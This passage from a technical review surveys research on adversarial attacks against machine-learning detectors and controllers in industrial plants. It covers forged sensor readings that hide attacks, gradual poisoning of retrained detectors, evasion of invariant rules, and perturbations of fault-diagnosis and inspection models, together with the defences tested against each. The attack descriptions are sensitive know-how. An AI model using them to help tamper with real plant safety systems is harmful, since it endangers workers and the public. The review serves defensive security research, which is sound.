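Replaying 15 signals made the attack easier to detect, because the old readings no longer matched the 67 true ones. The white-box attacker needed only four signals. The researchers picked the 15, four and two signals in the attacker's favour, choosing those that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often. The last row does not depend on that choice, and a single compromised PLC still reduced recall to 0.12. The black-box figure for one PLC assumes the intruder can read the whole plant's traffic. An intruder who could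 read only that PLC's signals reduced recall to 0.45.

Limiting what the intruder can record did not help much. With a tenth of the normal WADI data, less than a day and a half, the black-box attack on all signals reduced recall to 0.24, lower than with the full two weeks. The researchers think a short recording is enough because WADI is so repetitive. Changing the detector did not help either. On BATADAL, the same black-box network cut the recall of a recurrent detector from 0.63 to 0.12 and that of a convolutional one from 0.67 to 0.18, though the attacker had seen neither detector.

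Erba and colleagues also ran a detector live at WADI and repeated five of the disturbances there. The detector caught four of the five without concealment and none with either concealment attack. They simulated the change to the sensor values instead of intercepting network traffic, so the trial tested the computation of false readings more than the break-in. The white-box attacker's search took 0.6 seconds per time step on average for the WADI recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so at one reading a second it would sometimes have been late.

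The study assumed that SCADA only monitors the plant passively, so it did not test a plant that adds a watermark to its commands. The researchers note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent the attack but would hinder normal operation.

### Flat lines and random noise

In *No Need to Know Physics*, two of the same researchers tried much cruder forgeries, which an intruder can prepare in advance without a neural network or any model of the process. They replaced each reading with the sensor's long-run average, random noise of the usual mean and spread, or old recordings. They tested these on four published detectors that don't use deep learning, and three of the detectors failed.

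One of the three detectors monitors a single signal, which in this test was a tank level at SWaT. It converts a long stretch of readings into a point and measures how far that point lies from the centre of the normal points. The centre represents average behaviour, so a flat line at the average lands close to it. The flat line cut recall from 0.63 to 0.06, and random noise worked equally well.

Another detector predicts each BATADAL pressure reading from the previous 20 and accumulates the prediction errors. Disguising the attack with a constant, the easiest signal to predict, cut recall from 0.28 to zero. Noise with the sensor's full spread was harder to predict and set off slightly more alarms than the undisguised attack, but halving the spread reduced recall to 0.005.

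The detector that failed most surprisingly used rules that software had extracted from normal data, in the form "when this event happens, that reading should follow". If every signal is constant, no events happen and the rules never apply. Recall on BATADAL fell from 0.47 to 0.0005, and falsifying just four of the 43 signals lowered it to about 0.01. Impossible values, such as a pump setting that does not exist, also passed because no rule covered them. The researchers had to rebuild this detector from its published description and could not reproduce its original results on SWaT or WADI, so the original may behave differently.

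The detector that best withstood the attacks was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between normal and abnormal data. Its input was three readings from a SWaT simulator and the same three readings 100 time steps later. Its recall stayed at 1.00 under attacks that used constants or noise. Replaying all three signals reduced recall to zero, but replaying two reduced it only to 0.77.

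To find out why, the researchers removed parts of the input and retrained the detector. Without the later readings, sending each sensor's median value brought recall to zero. When the input was limited to one sensor at two points in time, every forgery worked. Training on normal data alone made no difference. The protection therefore came from comparing several sensors with each other and over time. The failed detectors had learned typical values but not how the plant moves from one state to the next. The study did not try an attack designed for the support vector machine, because that needs access to the model or a substitute for it. It also used only three simulated signals, far fewer than a plant has.

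The paper points out that a person looking at the screen would easily notice most of these forgeries. A tank level that stays constant for an hour while the pumps run is suspicious, and a simple program could check for it. An intruder could then try to evade that check by adding a little noise.

### Rules from the plant's design

Engineers can also write the rules instead of extracting them from data. SWaT has 23 such rules, known as invariants, that link its sensors and actuators. One requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds after the raw-water tank's level falls to 500 millimetres. Such checks need no training, and each alarm comes with a reason.

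Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether an insider could get past the rules and a neural detector at the same time. The detector predicts the plant's next state from the last 12 seconds of data and flags an anomaly when a signal's accumulated prediction error passes a limit. The insider alters data between the physical equipment and the PLCs and knows the neural network completely, but can learn only whether a given set of data passes the rules.

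The researchers shifted each sensor reading by 1% or 10% in the direction given by the network's gradient. The shift reduced the prediction error during an attack, to hide it, and increased the error during normal operation, to cause false alarms. Valves and pumps have only a few possible states, so the program switched them to a neighbouring state instead.

On SWaT, a 1% change to the sensor readings alone reduced the detector's accuracy from 89% to 52%, and a 10% change that also included the actuators reduced it to 29%. On WADI, accuracy fell from 71% to 53% and 32% respectively. In the strongest attack on SWaT, recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, while precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, fell from 0.96 to 0.12. That attack caused many false alarms but hid little. The 1% change did hide attacks, reducing recall to 0.53. The researchers relabelled the data after each alteration,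 because altered readings can themselves count as an attack, so the results may not be strictly comparable with one another.

The rules caught 88% of the adversarial attacks on SWaT and brought accuracy back to 86%, but these attacks were not designed to evade the rules. One rule, which ties two pumps to the reading of a water-quality analyser, accounted for 71% of the detections, and seven rules never fired.

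Jia and colleagues then made the attack adaptive by adding a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates of each round and recombines them. The algorithm leaves the sensor values alone and looks for the smallest change to the valve and pump states that passes every rule. Detection accuracy fell to 40%, and none of the rules raised an alarm. The attack defeats the hand-written rules, but only if the insider can repeatedly test whether a forgery sets off the alarm, which an insider with a copy of the rules could do.

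### Training on altered data

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from manipulated inputs, does not suit a reconstruction-based detector well. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply at all, because the detector learns only from normal data and has no attack class to which examples could be added. Researchers have avoided this problem by training a separate classifier that has an attack class.

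Jia and colleagues trained a small neural network and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) to distinguish original data from data their own attack had altered. Both were about 99% accurate or better when the test data contained the same kind and size of change as the training data. Other changes were harder to recognise. On SWaT, a network trained on 10% changes to the sensors was right half the time on 1% changes, no better than guessing. Training on the smallest change worked better, and a random forest trained on 1% changes recognised all four variants with 99% accuracy. The altered data therefore had a recognisable pattern, but the researchers did not let the attacker adapt to these classifiers, so an intruder might be able to avoid leaving one.

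In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) used altered data to train classifiers to recognize attacks. They made 112,480 altered samples from the SWaT attack recordings with the Jacobian saliency map attack, a white-box method that finds the few inputs that most influence a model's output and changes them step by step. They trained three classifiers on these samples and 410,400 normal records. They tested the classifiers on the original attack recordings and reported an accuracy of 95%.

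The random forest labelled every record normal, which made it 88% accurate even though it missed all 53,900 attack records. The best classifier, a gradient-boosting model, caught 34,060 of them, or 63%, with no false alarms. Even this result may overstate how well the method works. The altered samples were modified versions of the same attacks that the researchers used for testing, so the classifiers had in effect already seen those attacks. The study does not show how well a classifier would detect a new kind of attack, or an intruder who alters readings to evade it.

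### Teaching the detector the wrong idea of normal

Equipment wears and demand shifts, so a detector trained last year may raise alarms over ordinary changes. Many plants could reasonably deal with this by retraining on recent data, but an intruder who controls a sensor can poison the detector through that data. Kravchik and colleagues studied this attack on an autoencoder-based detector. Their intruder controls one sensor and sends false values from it to both the PLC and the detector. Only data that raises no alarm goes into the next round of training, so the intruder has to change the values gradually.

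Their simpler method moves the readings in small steps along a straight line from the normal signal to the planned attack. If a step would raise an alarm, the intruder makes it smaller. Otherwise, the detector learns from the new readings, and the next step starts from there. In an idealised case, suppose the attack shifts a reading by 1.0, the alarm sounds when a residual exceeds 0.2, and the detector fully accepts whatever it last learned. Four steps of 0.2 bring the reading to 0.8, so the attack itself is only 0.2 away and raises no alarm. With a threshold of 0.1, the same attack takes nine steps. Real detectors keep some older data in their training, which slows the drift. The other method calculates how each poisoned sample would change the network's weights. It did better on artificial signals but not on SWaT.

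Both methods were tested on seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank level. When the detector modelled only two time steps at once, the simpler method hid all seven attacks, using 1 to 11 poisoned samples for each. A sample is a stretch of readings that covers at least one full cycle of the signal. When the detector modelled 30 time steps, the simpler method failed on one attack and needed 5 to 39 samples for each of the others. If each sample needs its own retraining and the plant retrains weekly, 39 samples would take about nine months. In that time, an operator might notice or the process might change enough to undo the poisoning.

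One defence is to lengthen the sequence. This lowered the detector's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on all the SWaT attacks only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. Another is to lower the threshold, which raised the number of samples the intruder needed and made some attacks impossible. On SWaT the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without false alarms. A third is to run two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones. On artificial signals, the intruder then needed 62 samples to hide a large attack from both, compared with 8 and 5 for each alone, but still succeeded. All three tests were adaptive in the sense that the poisoning method targeted the strengthened detector with full knowledge of it.

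Many plants build a detector once from archived data instead of updating it continuously. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, from August 2026, examines what happens when attack data in such an archive is labeled normal, through tampering or careless record-keeping. The researchers trained eleven detectors on SWaT data. They added attack records amounting to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training data, chosen at random or because they were close to the average normal state. In a further test they instead added small random noise to some normal records. The table gives the largest fall in F1 across all conditions for eight of the detectors.

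| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on 30-second sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (density of nearby points) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder on single time steps | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.813 | 0.045 |
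| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Random attack records at the 1% level lowered the sequence autoencoder's score from 0.88 to 0.44 and that of nearest neighbours from 0.85 to 0.34. The added noise did little harm, but the researchers tested only one strength. Detectors that judge a record by its closest neighbours were affected most, as one would expect, because a single mislabelled record makes every similar attack look normal. The score of PCA, which summarises the whole dataset in a few directions, barely changed.

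The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. For most detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so neighbouring seconds of the same attack could land in both the training and the test data. At 1%, they added roughly one record for every 20 seconds of attack, which gives a neighbour-based detector near copies of many of the attack records it is tested on. They also set each alarm threshold using clean, labelled data, which a plant with a corrupted archive may not have. The added records were not designed to do the most damage. The paper cites earlier work on computer networks in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors, so PCA's stability in this experiment does not guarantee that it would withstand an adaptive intruder.

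The practical advice from both studies concerns the data more than the model. A plant can keep a copy of early, trusted recordings that no later process can overwrite, and test every retrained detector on that copy and on known attacks before using it. Kravchik and colleagues' method already accounts for part of this test, because it checks that clean data still raises no alarm. It would have more difficulty if the plant also tested the detector on a stored example of the attack being hidden. Neither study tested such a check.

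### What a dataset from one testbed cannot show

For attacks on sensors, the SWaT dataset records only the false values, so the data alone don't show how full a tank really was. Kravchik and colleagues tried to reconstruct the real tank levels but found the results too imprecise, so they simulated the seven attacks using normal data instead. Jia and colleagues left open whether their attack could break the plant.

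Seven days of normal operation also capture little of how a plant varies over a year. A threshold that gives no false alarms in eleven days may give several a month once the seasons change. Kravchik and colleagues cite work on two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, where the process had drifted so far that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer.

Everyone who uses the dataset knows the 36 attacks. Jia and colleagues set their alarm limits by looking at the attack data, which makes a detector look better than it would perform against an unexpected attack. They also warn that people labelled the records by hand and that some labels may be wrong. Two of the studies report different numbers of attack records, 53,900 and 54,621, in files of the same length.

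SWaT is also small, with a few dozen signals that repeat in regular cycles, and its design is known in detail. A refinery has thousands of signals, and its products change from week to week. Forgery could be harder there because an intruder must keep more signals consistent with one another, or easier because a detector needs a looser threshold when normal operation varies so much. Results from a second water testbed on the same campus cannot show which is the case.

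## False measurements in fault diagnosis and process control

Research on chemical plants depends even more heavily on a single source of data, a simulation called the Tennessee Eastman process. Downs and Vogel published this fictitious plant in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. It has a reactor, a condenser, a vapour-liquid separator, a recycle compressor and a stripper that purifies the product. Four reactants form two products and release heat. The process is unstable without feedback control, as *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) notes, so an attacker can do harm simply by hiding a change from the controller. Companies rarely publish records of their faults, and *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes the Tennessee Eastman data as the only larger dataset available until then for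 this kind of machine learning.

The simulator can produce faults on demand, such as the loss of a feed stream, a sticking cooling-water valve or a slow drift in the reaction. A fault-diagnosis network learns to tell these faults apart. It takes in a short stretch of recent readings and outputs a probability for normal operation and for each fault it was trained on, and engineers treat the most probable one as the diagnosis. The detectors at SWaT only raised an alarm, but a diagnosis network also identifies a likely cause, so an attacker can send a repair crew to the wrong valve without suppressing the alarm.

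### Attacks on three diagnosis networks

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) tested how easily false readings change the diagnosis in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. They used an enlarged version of the dataset, with 28 faults and 100 simulated runs of each, and trained three networks on windows of 32 time steps. Each window holds 1,664 values from 52 signals. A multilayer perceptron reads these values as a single list, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network processes them step by step, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides filters along the time axis. On unaltered data, the networks identified the correct state for 89%, 91% and 90% of windows, respectively.

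The researchers scaled each signal to a standard deviation of 1, so the perturbation budget ε is measured in standard deviations. If a temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, ε = 0.03 allows a change of 0.06 degrees. They tried six attacks with budgets up to 0.30. One adds random noise. Four are white-box attacks: the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD, DeepFool (which moves towards the nearest wrong answer) and Carlini-Wagner (which looks for a small change that still causes an error). The sixth is a black-box attack, in which the attacker records the network's inputs and outputs, trains a substitute network on them and applies FGSM to the substitute.

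At ε = 0.03, FGSM lowered accuracy to between 49% and 54%. The substitute-model attack lowered it to between 52% and 54% without any knowledge of the target's design. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 75% to 88%. At ε = 0.15, noise alone lowered the accuracy of all three networks to about 50%, so a worn sensor could make the diagnosis unreliable even without an attacker.

These attacks are easier in the benchmark than they would be in a plant. They alter all 52 signals, including valve positions, and ignore the physical links between them. They also compute a separate change for each window, whereas in a plant each reading belongs to 32 successive windows and an intruder can send it only once. The accuracy figures also do not show how many faults the networks classified as normal operation, which would usually be the most dangerous error.

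Limiting the attacker to fewer signals may not help much. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) let a black-box attacker change only one variable. On the Tennessee Eastman process, the attack succeeded almost as often as the strongest comparable white-box attack that could change all variables, and on a dataset of steel-plate defects it succeeded more often. Training the classifiers on these one-variable examples defended against the attack and improved accuracy.

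### Defences and the accuracy they cost

Pozdnyakov and colleagues then protected the networks in six ways. For adversarial training, they trained the networks on equal amounts of normal and PGD-altered windows, with perturbations of up to 0.30. An autoencoder filter reconstructs the readings before the network sees them. Quantisation rounds each value to one of 32 levels, which removes a small change unless it crosses a rounding boundary. Gradient regularisation penalises the network during training if a small step in the worst direction changes its output. In distillation, a second network learns from the softened probabilities of the first. The sixth method, their own proposal, combines FGSM-based adversarial training at ε = 0.1 with rounding to 256 levels.

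The table gives the TCN's accuracy at ε = 0.15. The benchmark has no accuracy on clean data for regularisation or distillation, so the table uses their accuracy under the weakest random noise, which lowers the unprotected network's accuracy by only one point.

| Defence | Unaltered data | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
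| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder filter | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Quantisation | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Gradient regularisation | about 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Distillation | about 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial training with quantisation | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Distillation was the best defence against FGSM and PGD, but the substitute-model attack brought the distilled network down to 0.32, below the unprotected one, even though that attacker knows less about the network. This happens when a defence hides the gradient from the attacker but leaves the network's mistakes in place, so testing only with FGSM and PGD would miss the weakness.

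The combined defense keeps nearly all the accuracy on clean data and withstands most of the attacks, but PGD cuts accuracy to 0.48. The defense was trained on single-step attacks, while PGD takes multiple steps and finds changes that were absent from the training. The defense also protects some networks less than others, and the substitute-model attack reduced the multilayer perceptron's accuracy to 0.54.

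Only adversarial training kept accuracy at about 0.75 against every attack, but it raised the share of wrong diagnoses on unaltered data from 10% to 23%. Against PGD at this budget, the hardened network would be right more often overall only if more than a quarter of the plant's windows were manipulated. That average understates the value of the defence, since an attacker needs only a few well-chosen moments. A plant could run both the hardened and the original network and treat disagreement as a warning, but they would disagree on at least 13% of unaltered windows.

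The less computationally demanding form of adversarial training protects only against changes of the size used in training. A network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.1 kept its 90% accuracy on clean data, but changes of 0.05 and 0.2 still fooled it, so an attacker could get past it by making a smaller change. Pozdnyakov and colleagues ran the same six attacks against every defence instead of designing one for each, so an attacker who adapted to the defence would probably lower several of these figures further.

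### From the simulator to a real plant

Accuracy on clean data has continued to improve. *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* (2026) reaches 93.6% on the Tennessee Eastman process. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) finds that ensembles are best at detecting faults and bidirectional sequence networks at identifying them. It also notes that pilot plants change their settings on purpose and seldom have labelled faults, so a network there has few examples for learning to tell experiments from malfunctions. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), a language model uses the evidence of one run to pick the fault from a list of candidates, and falsified readings would corrupt that evidence too.

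Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested whether simulator results hold on real equipment. Blakely compared eleven anomaly detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and on a real sodium test loop with 143 channels. Blakely wrote disturbances, such as a drifting sensor or small set point changes that look like an operator's, and applied them to recordings from both systems. The detectors' thresholds allowed about three false alarms a day.

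On the simulator, the best classical statistical detector flagged every altered time step in six of seven disturbances, and the best neural detector flagged at least 89% of them in two. On the sodium loop, no neural detector flagged more than 12% in any disturbance. The classical detectors still flagged every altered step in seven of nine disturbances, but their rate for an artificial oscillation in the flow fell from 100% to 6%. No detector caught replayed readings on either system. The ranking of the detectors carried over to the sodium loop better than their detection rates did, which suggests that a simulator can help a plant choose a method but not predict how well it will work.

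The sodium loop ran at steady state for 96% of the recorded segments. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change product. The disturbances were also not adaptive.

### A moved sensor and an altered machine

An attacker can also change what a sensor measures without editing the data. Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, tried this on a working fan with a 7.5-kilowatt motor at a fibre factory in Xanthi, Greece. A vibration sensor sat on the fan's housing. Every minute, software turned a four-second recording into four vibration measures and added the motor's speed, temperature and current. Four networks classified the fan as normal or as having a bearing fault, an unbalanced impeller or a cracked support. On ordinary data they were 97% to 98% accurate.

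The researchers worked with the maintenance department to make five reversible changes during scheduled production stops, then ran the networks without retraining them. The table shows the most frequent output of the most accurate network, a ResNet50-1D.

| Change | Most frequent answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved 5 mm and turned by about 15° | Normal | 50.4% |
| One bolt of the motor base loosened | Support cracking | 66.9% |
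| New bearing fitted to a worn, uneven shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Bolts of the bearing housing loosened | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Small magnet stuck to the impeller | Impeller unbalancing | 89.3% |

The researchers averaged these shares into an index of how firmly a network mistakes a change for something else. The ResNet50-1D scored 67.3% and the other three networks scored 67.8% to 71.7%, a small difference for one run on one fan.

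The paper calls all five changes adversarial attacks, but only the first alters the data. A magnet on the impeller unbalances it, so the network was right to report an imbalance in 89% of cases. "Bearing fault" is also a useful answer when the bearing housing is loose. The badly fitted shaft did cause a real error, because the network mostly classified a defective machine as normal. Moving the sensor left the fan in good order, so "normal" was the correct answer, and the network gave it in half of cases. The manipulation succeeded in the other half, mainly in the 35.8% of cases where the network reported a cracked support.

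A second sensor, mounted correctly beside the first, can show whether the machine or the measurement has changed. If both give the same reading, the machine has changed, and whoever loosened the bolt has committed sabotage or made a maintenance mistake. If the readings differ, the measurement is wrong. Clamping a small shaker next to the sensor manipulates data, because the vibration does not come from the fan. Intention does not affect the test, because a sensor that works loose by itself produces the same false data as one that an intruder turns. Separating machine faults from false measurements matters for the defence, because a network retrained to ignore a loose bearing housing would learn to ignore a real fault.

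Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues avoided that mistake by giving the changes their own labels. Their hybrid defence leaves the trained ResNet50-1D unchanged and trains a simpler classifier on the values from its second-to-last layer, using labelled examples of the real faults and the five changes. A random forest reached 96.5% accuracy and lowered the index from 67.3% to 0.14%. LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees one after another, came close with 96.3% and 0.9%, and its model takes up 3 megabytes instead of 276.

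These results show that the five changes leave recognisable traces, but they give little evidence that the classifier would detect new changes. It was trained on one magnet, one sensor offset and one loosened bolt. The researchers also made each change during a different production stop, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the temperature or motor speed on those days. They acknowledge that labelled attack data are costly and that they could not repeat the interventions without disrupting production.

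### Soft sensors

A soft sensor, or virtual sensor, is a model that estimates a quantity the plant does not measure directly, such as the purity of a product that a laboratory checks only every few hours. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes how one is put into use. A team uses process knowledge to choose the input variables, cleans the historical data, trains a model and observes its estimates for a period. If the estimates are consistently reasonable, the soft sensor becomes the measuring device in a control loop. If they are poor, the team can retrain the model on the latest data, which allows the same gradual poisoning as in the SWaT experiments.

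A false estimate misleads the operator, and the controller also acts on it. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues summarise work by Kong and Ge, who attacked soft sensors by pushing their output as high or as low as possible. The attacker did not need to know the true value, and the altered inputs remained smooth and plausible.

In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) measured such errors on a soft sensor that estimates how much fuel enters an engine. The network has only 32 hidden units, because it has to fit on an engine controller. On unaltered data its average error was 6.6%. Random noise of up to 1% on one sensor and 0.1% on the other raised the error to 8.8%, and a PGD attack within the same limits raised it to 43.9%. Adding random noise to the training data only reduced the error under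 attack to 33.4%.

They then trained a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can push the output beyond a certain range. For each input, an algorithm computes a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on everything the network could output if the sensors were off by the permitted amounts. With y as the true value, training minimises

max( (ℓ − y)², (u − y)² )

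If the true value is 0.50 and the bounds are 0.46 and 0.58, the error cannot exceed 0.08. Training aims to reduce this maximum error. The certified network's average error under attack was 16.4%, and an exact solver proved that it could not exceed 16.5%. However, this training raised the error on unaltered data from 6.6% to 10.8%.

Wong and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by concentrating the training on the upper part of the range, where accuracy matters most. The error there was about 3% on unaltered data, and the average error was guaranteed not to exceed 10.7%. The proofs cover the 1,000 test cases and sensor changes within the chosen limits. Those limits were meant for measurement noise, so the guarantee does not cover an intruder who can shift a reading by 5%.

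### How a false value feeds back through the loop

The process model from the watermarking example also shows what a controller does with a false value. As before, x(k) is the deviation from the set point and the controller applies −L times the reading, but now the sensor reads too high by a constant b. Without disturbances,

x(k+1) = a·x(k) − L·(x(k) + b) = (a − L)·x(k) − L·b

and if a − L lies between −1 and 1, the deviation settles at

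x = −L·b / (1 − a + L)

The constant a describes how the process behaves by itself. If a is below 1, a deviation dies away. If a is 1, the deviation stays, as in a closed tank, and if a is above 1, it grows, as in a reactor whose heat speeds up its own reaction. With a = 1, L = 0.5 and a reading 10 units too high, the true value falls to 5, 7.5 and then 8.75 units below the set point, and approaches 10 units below it. The reading goes from 10 units above the set point to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so the display appears to return to normal while the process moves away from its set point.

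The table shows three such processes, with L chosen so that a − L is 0.5 in each. The last two columns give the deviation after 20 steps in two cases. In the first, the sensor is frozen at the set point while the true value is off by 1. In the second, an attacker sends the worst command that a cap of 1 unit per step allows.

| a | L | Final deviation if the reading is 10 too high | Frozen reading | Worst capped commands |
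|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −6 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −10 | 1 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | −14 | 38 | 187 |

The unstable process amplifies the false offset, and a frozen reading is enough to make it run away. A soft sensor can also cause a runaway if it shows less than about 29% of each true deviation, because the controller in the last row is then too weak to hold the process. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) applies stability theory to loops that contain neural virtual sensors. Stability alone does not protect against a constant offset, because all three loops in the table remain stable with one but settle at the wrong value.

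In a larger plant the error also spreads to other equipment. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulated four connected tanks and falsified one sensor after 125 seconds. A redesigned controller reduced the effect on two of the tanks and increased it on the other two. An engineer would have to decide which tanks matter more before choosing this controller.

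### Learned controllers, fallbacks and fixed limits

In some plants, engineers compute the controller directly from recorded commands and readings, without first building a model of the process. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows that an attacker who alters those records can make the resulting controller unstable without knowing how the engineer will compute it. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the plant and falsifies sensor data during collection. The resulting control loop had a spectral radius of 2.674. The spectral radius corresponds to a − L for a process with many variables. Deviations grow when it is above 1, and at 2.674 they grow more than a hundredfold in five steps. The anomaly score of the falsified data stayed practically at zero,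 so an anomaly check would have passed the data. Engineers could still catch the problem by testing the new controller on a separately built model before connecting it to the plant.

An attacker can also deceive a finished controller. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) search for small changes to the reported state that make a learned controller act wrongly. They defend the controller with a shield in simulations that include F-16 navigation and humanoid robots. The shield works without knowledge of the controller's inner workings, which is useful when a supplier does not disclose them.

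A plant can get similar protection from a much simpler fallback controller. Suppose a tank overflows at 50 centimetres above its set point, and in one step a command can raise the level by at most 5 centimetres and disturbances by at most 1. A supervisor program lets the learned controller run until the level reaches 44 centimetres above the set point, then closes the inlet and drains the tank. Since 44 + 5 + 1 = 50, the tank cannot overflow, whatever the learned controller commands. Engineers have to verify only the supervisor and the draining routine, however complicated the learned controller is.

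The argument assumes that the level reading is true. If an attacker can lower the reading by 10 centimetres without being noticed, the switch has to happen at 34 centimetres, which narrows the range in which the learned controller can operate. If the attacker can report any value, no threshold on that sensor will help, and the tank needs a separate float switch wired directly to the inlet valve. The protection system at Natanz had no such independent source of measurements.

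Fixed limits on commands also reduce the damage. In the table above, the cap of 1 unit per step holds the self-settling process within 5 units, but it only slows the other two. Fixed limits on readings stop extreme values but detect little else. Blakely tested a simple limit alarm on the sodium loop. It raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate was zero at the three milder of four severity levels and 11% at the most severe.

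Once a plant has detected false readings, it can ignore its sensors and control the process using a model's predictions. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses this as a baseline for its own method, which keeps estimating which sensors to trust. Prediction alone works for a while on a process that settles by itself. On the unstable process in the table, an initial prediction error of 1 unit grows to 38 after 20 steps, so operators who ignore the sensors have only a short time to shut the process down.

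## Altered images in automated defect inspection

An attacker can alter far more values in a camera image than in a set of process sensor readings. The fault-diagnosis networks for the Tennessee Eastman process read 1,664 values at a time, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for inspection models, holds 150,528. In the fifty-sensor example, small changes added up to a large shift in the score, and an image has about 3,000 times as many values to change. No physical law relates neighbouring pixels as it does the flows at a pipe junction, so the values in an altered image are rarely inconsistent with each other.

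An attacker who alters inspection images aims to get a defective part accepted or a sound one scrapped, rather than to disturb the production process. Whether a missed defect also legally counts as a safety failure depends on the product and on how the EU AI Act defines a safety component.

### Learning from good parts only

Many inspection models are anomaly detectors trained only on good parts, because nobody can list every possible defect in advance. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which later researchers treat as the reference method for this approach.

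PatchCore uses a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network turns each image into a grid of vectors, each describing a small patch of the image and its surroundings. The vectors come from the network's middle layers, because the last layers lose fine detail and reflect everyday objects more than metal or fabric. PatchCore stores the vectors from all the defect-free images in a memory bank and does no further training. To speed up searches, it can keep as little as 1% of the vectors. It selects them one at a time, always adding the one farthest from those already selected, so even a small bank covers most of the range of normal appearance.

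To inspect a new part, PatchCore finds the closest stored vector m for each patch p and takes the largest of these distances as the score:

s = maxₚ ( minₘ ‖p − m‖ )

A bottle's initial score is the largest distance from any of its patches to the nearest vector stored in the bank, because one defective patch makes the whole part defective. If a chipped rim is at a distance of 4.0 and every other patch is within 1.2, the initial score is 4.0. A last step multiplies this score by a factor below 1, which is larger when the nearest stored vector is itself unusual.

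Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore mainly on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 images of 15 products and materials, including bottles, screws, carpet and leather. The 3,629 training images show only good parts, while the 1,725 test images also include parts with defects such as scratches and dents. PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6%, with less than half the error of the next best method.

### Raising good scores and lowering bad ones

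Researchers attack anomaly detectors by applying projected gradient descent (PGD) to the anomaly score instead of the loss. The attacker adds each step to the image of a good part to raise its score, or subtracts it from the image of a defective part to lower its score.

PatchCore scores an image by its most anomalous patch, which makes it easier to get a good part rejected than to hide a defect. An attacker can get a good part rejected by pushing a single patch away from everything in the memory bank, but hiding a defect requires bringing every patch of the defect close to some stored vector. Because PatchCore compares each patch with the whole bank, that vector can come from any place on any good part, so an altered scratch does not have to resemble the surface that should be there.

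PatchCore-style detectors measure each image patch's distance to the closest vector in a stored bank. That vector can change from one step of a PGD attack to the next, which makes the gradient too noisy for PGD. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* instead trains a small substitute network on 50 extra images of good parts to predict each patch's distance to the bank, and PGD follows that network's gradient. On MVTec AD, the attack lowered the AUROC of a PatchCore-style detector with four reference images per product from 97.5% to 25.8%.

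Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack in *PatchGuard*, with 1,000 steps and ε = 8/255. They attacked a range of published detectors, then strengthened several of them with adversarial training and attacked them again. The table gives the AUROC in per cent on MVTec AD, with their own detector, PatchGuard, in the last row.

| Detector | Ordinary training: unaltered images | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: unaltered images | Adversarial training: attacked |
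|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 3.9 | 92.3 | 14.3 |
| ReContrast | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 5.1 |
| SimpleNet | 99.6 | 2.3 | 91.1 | 18.1 |
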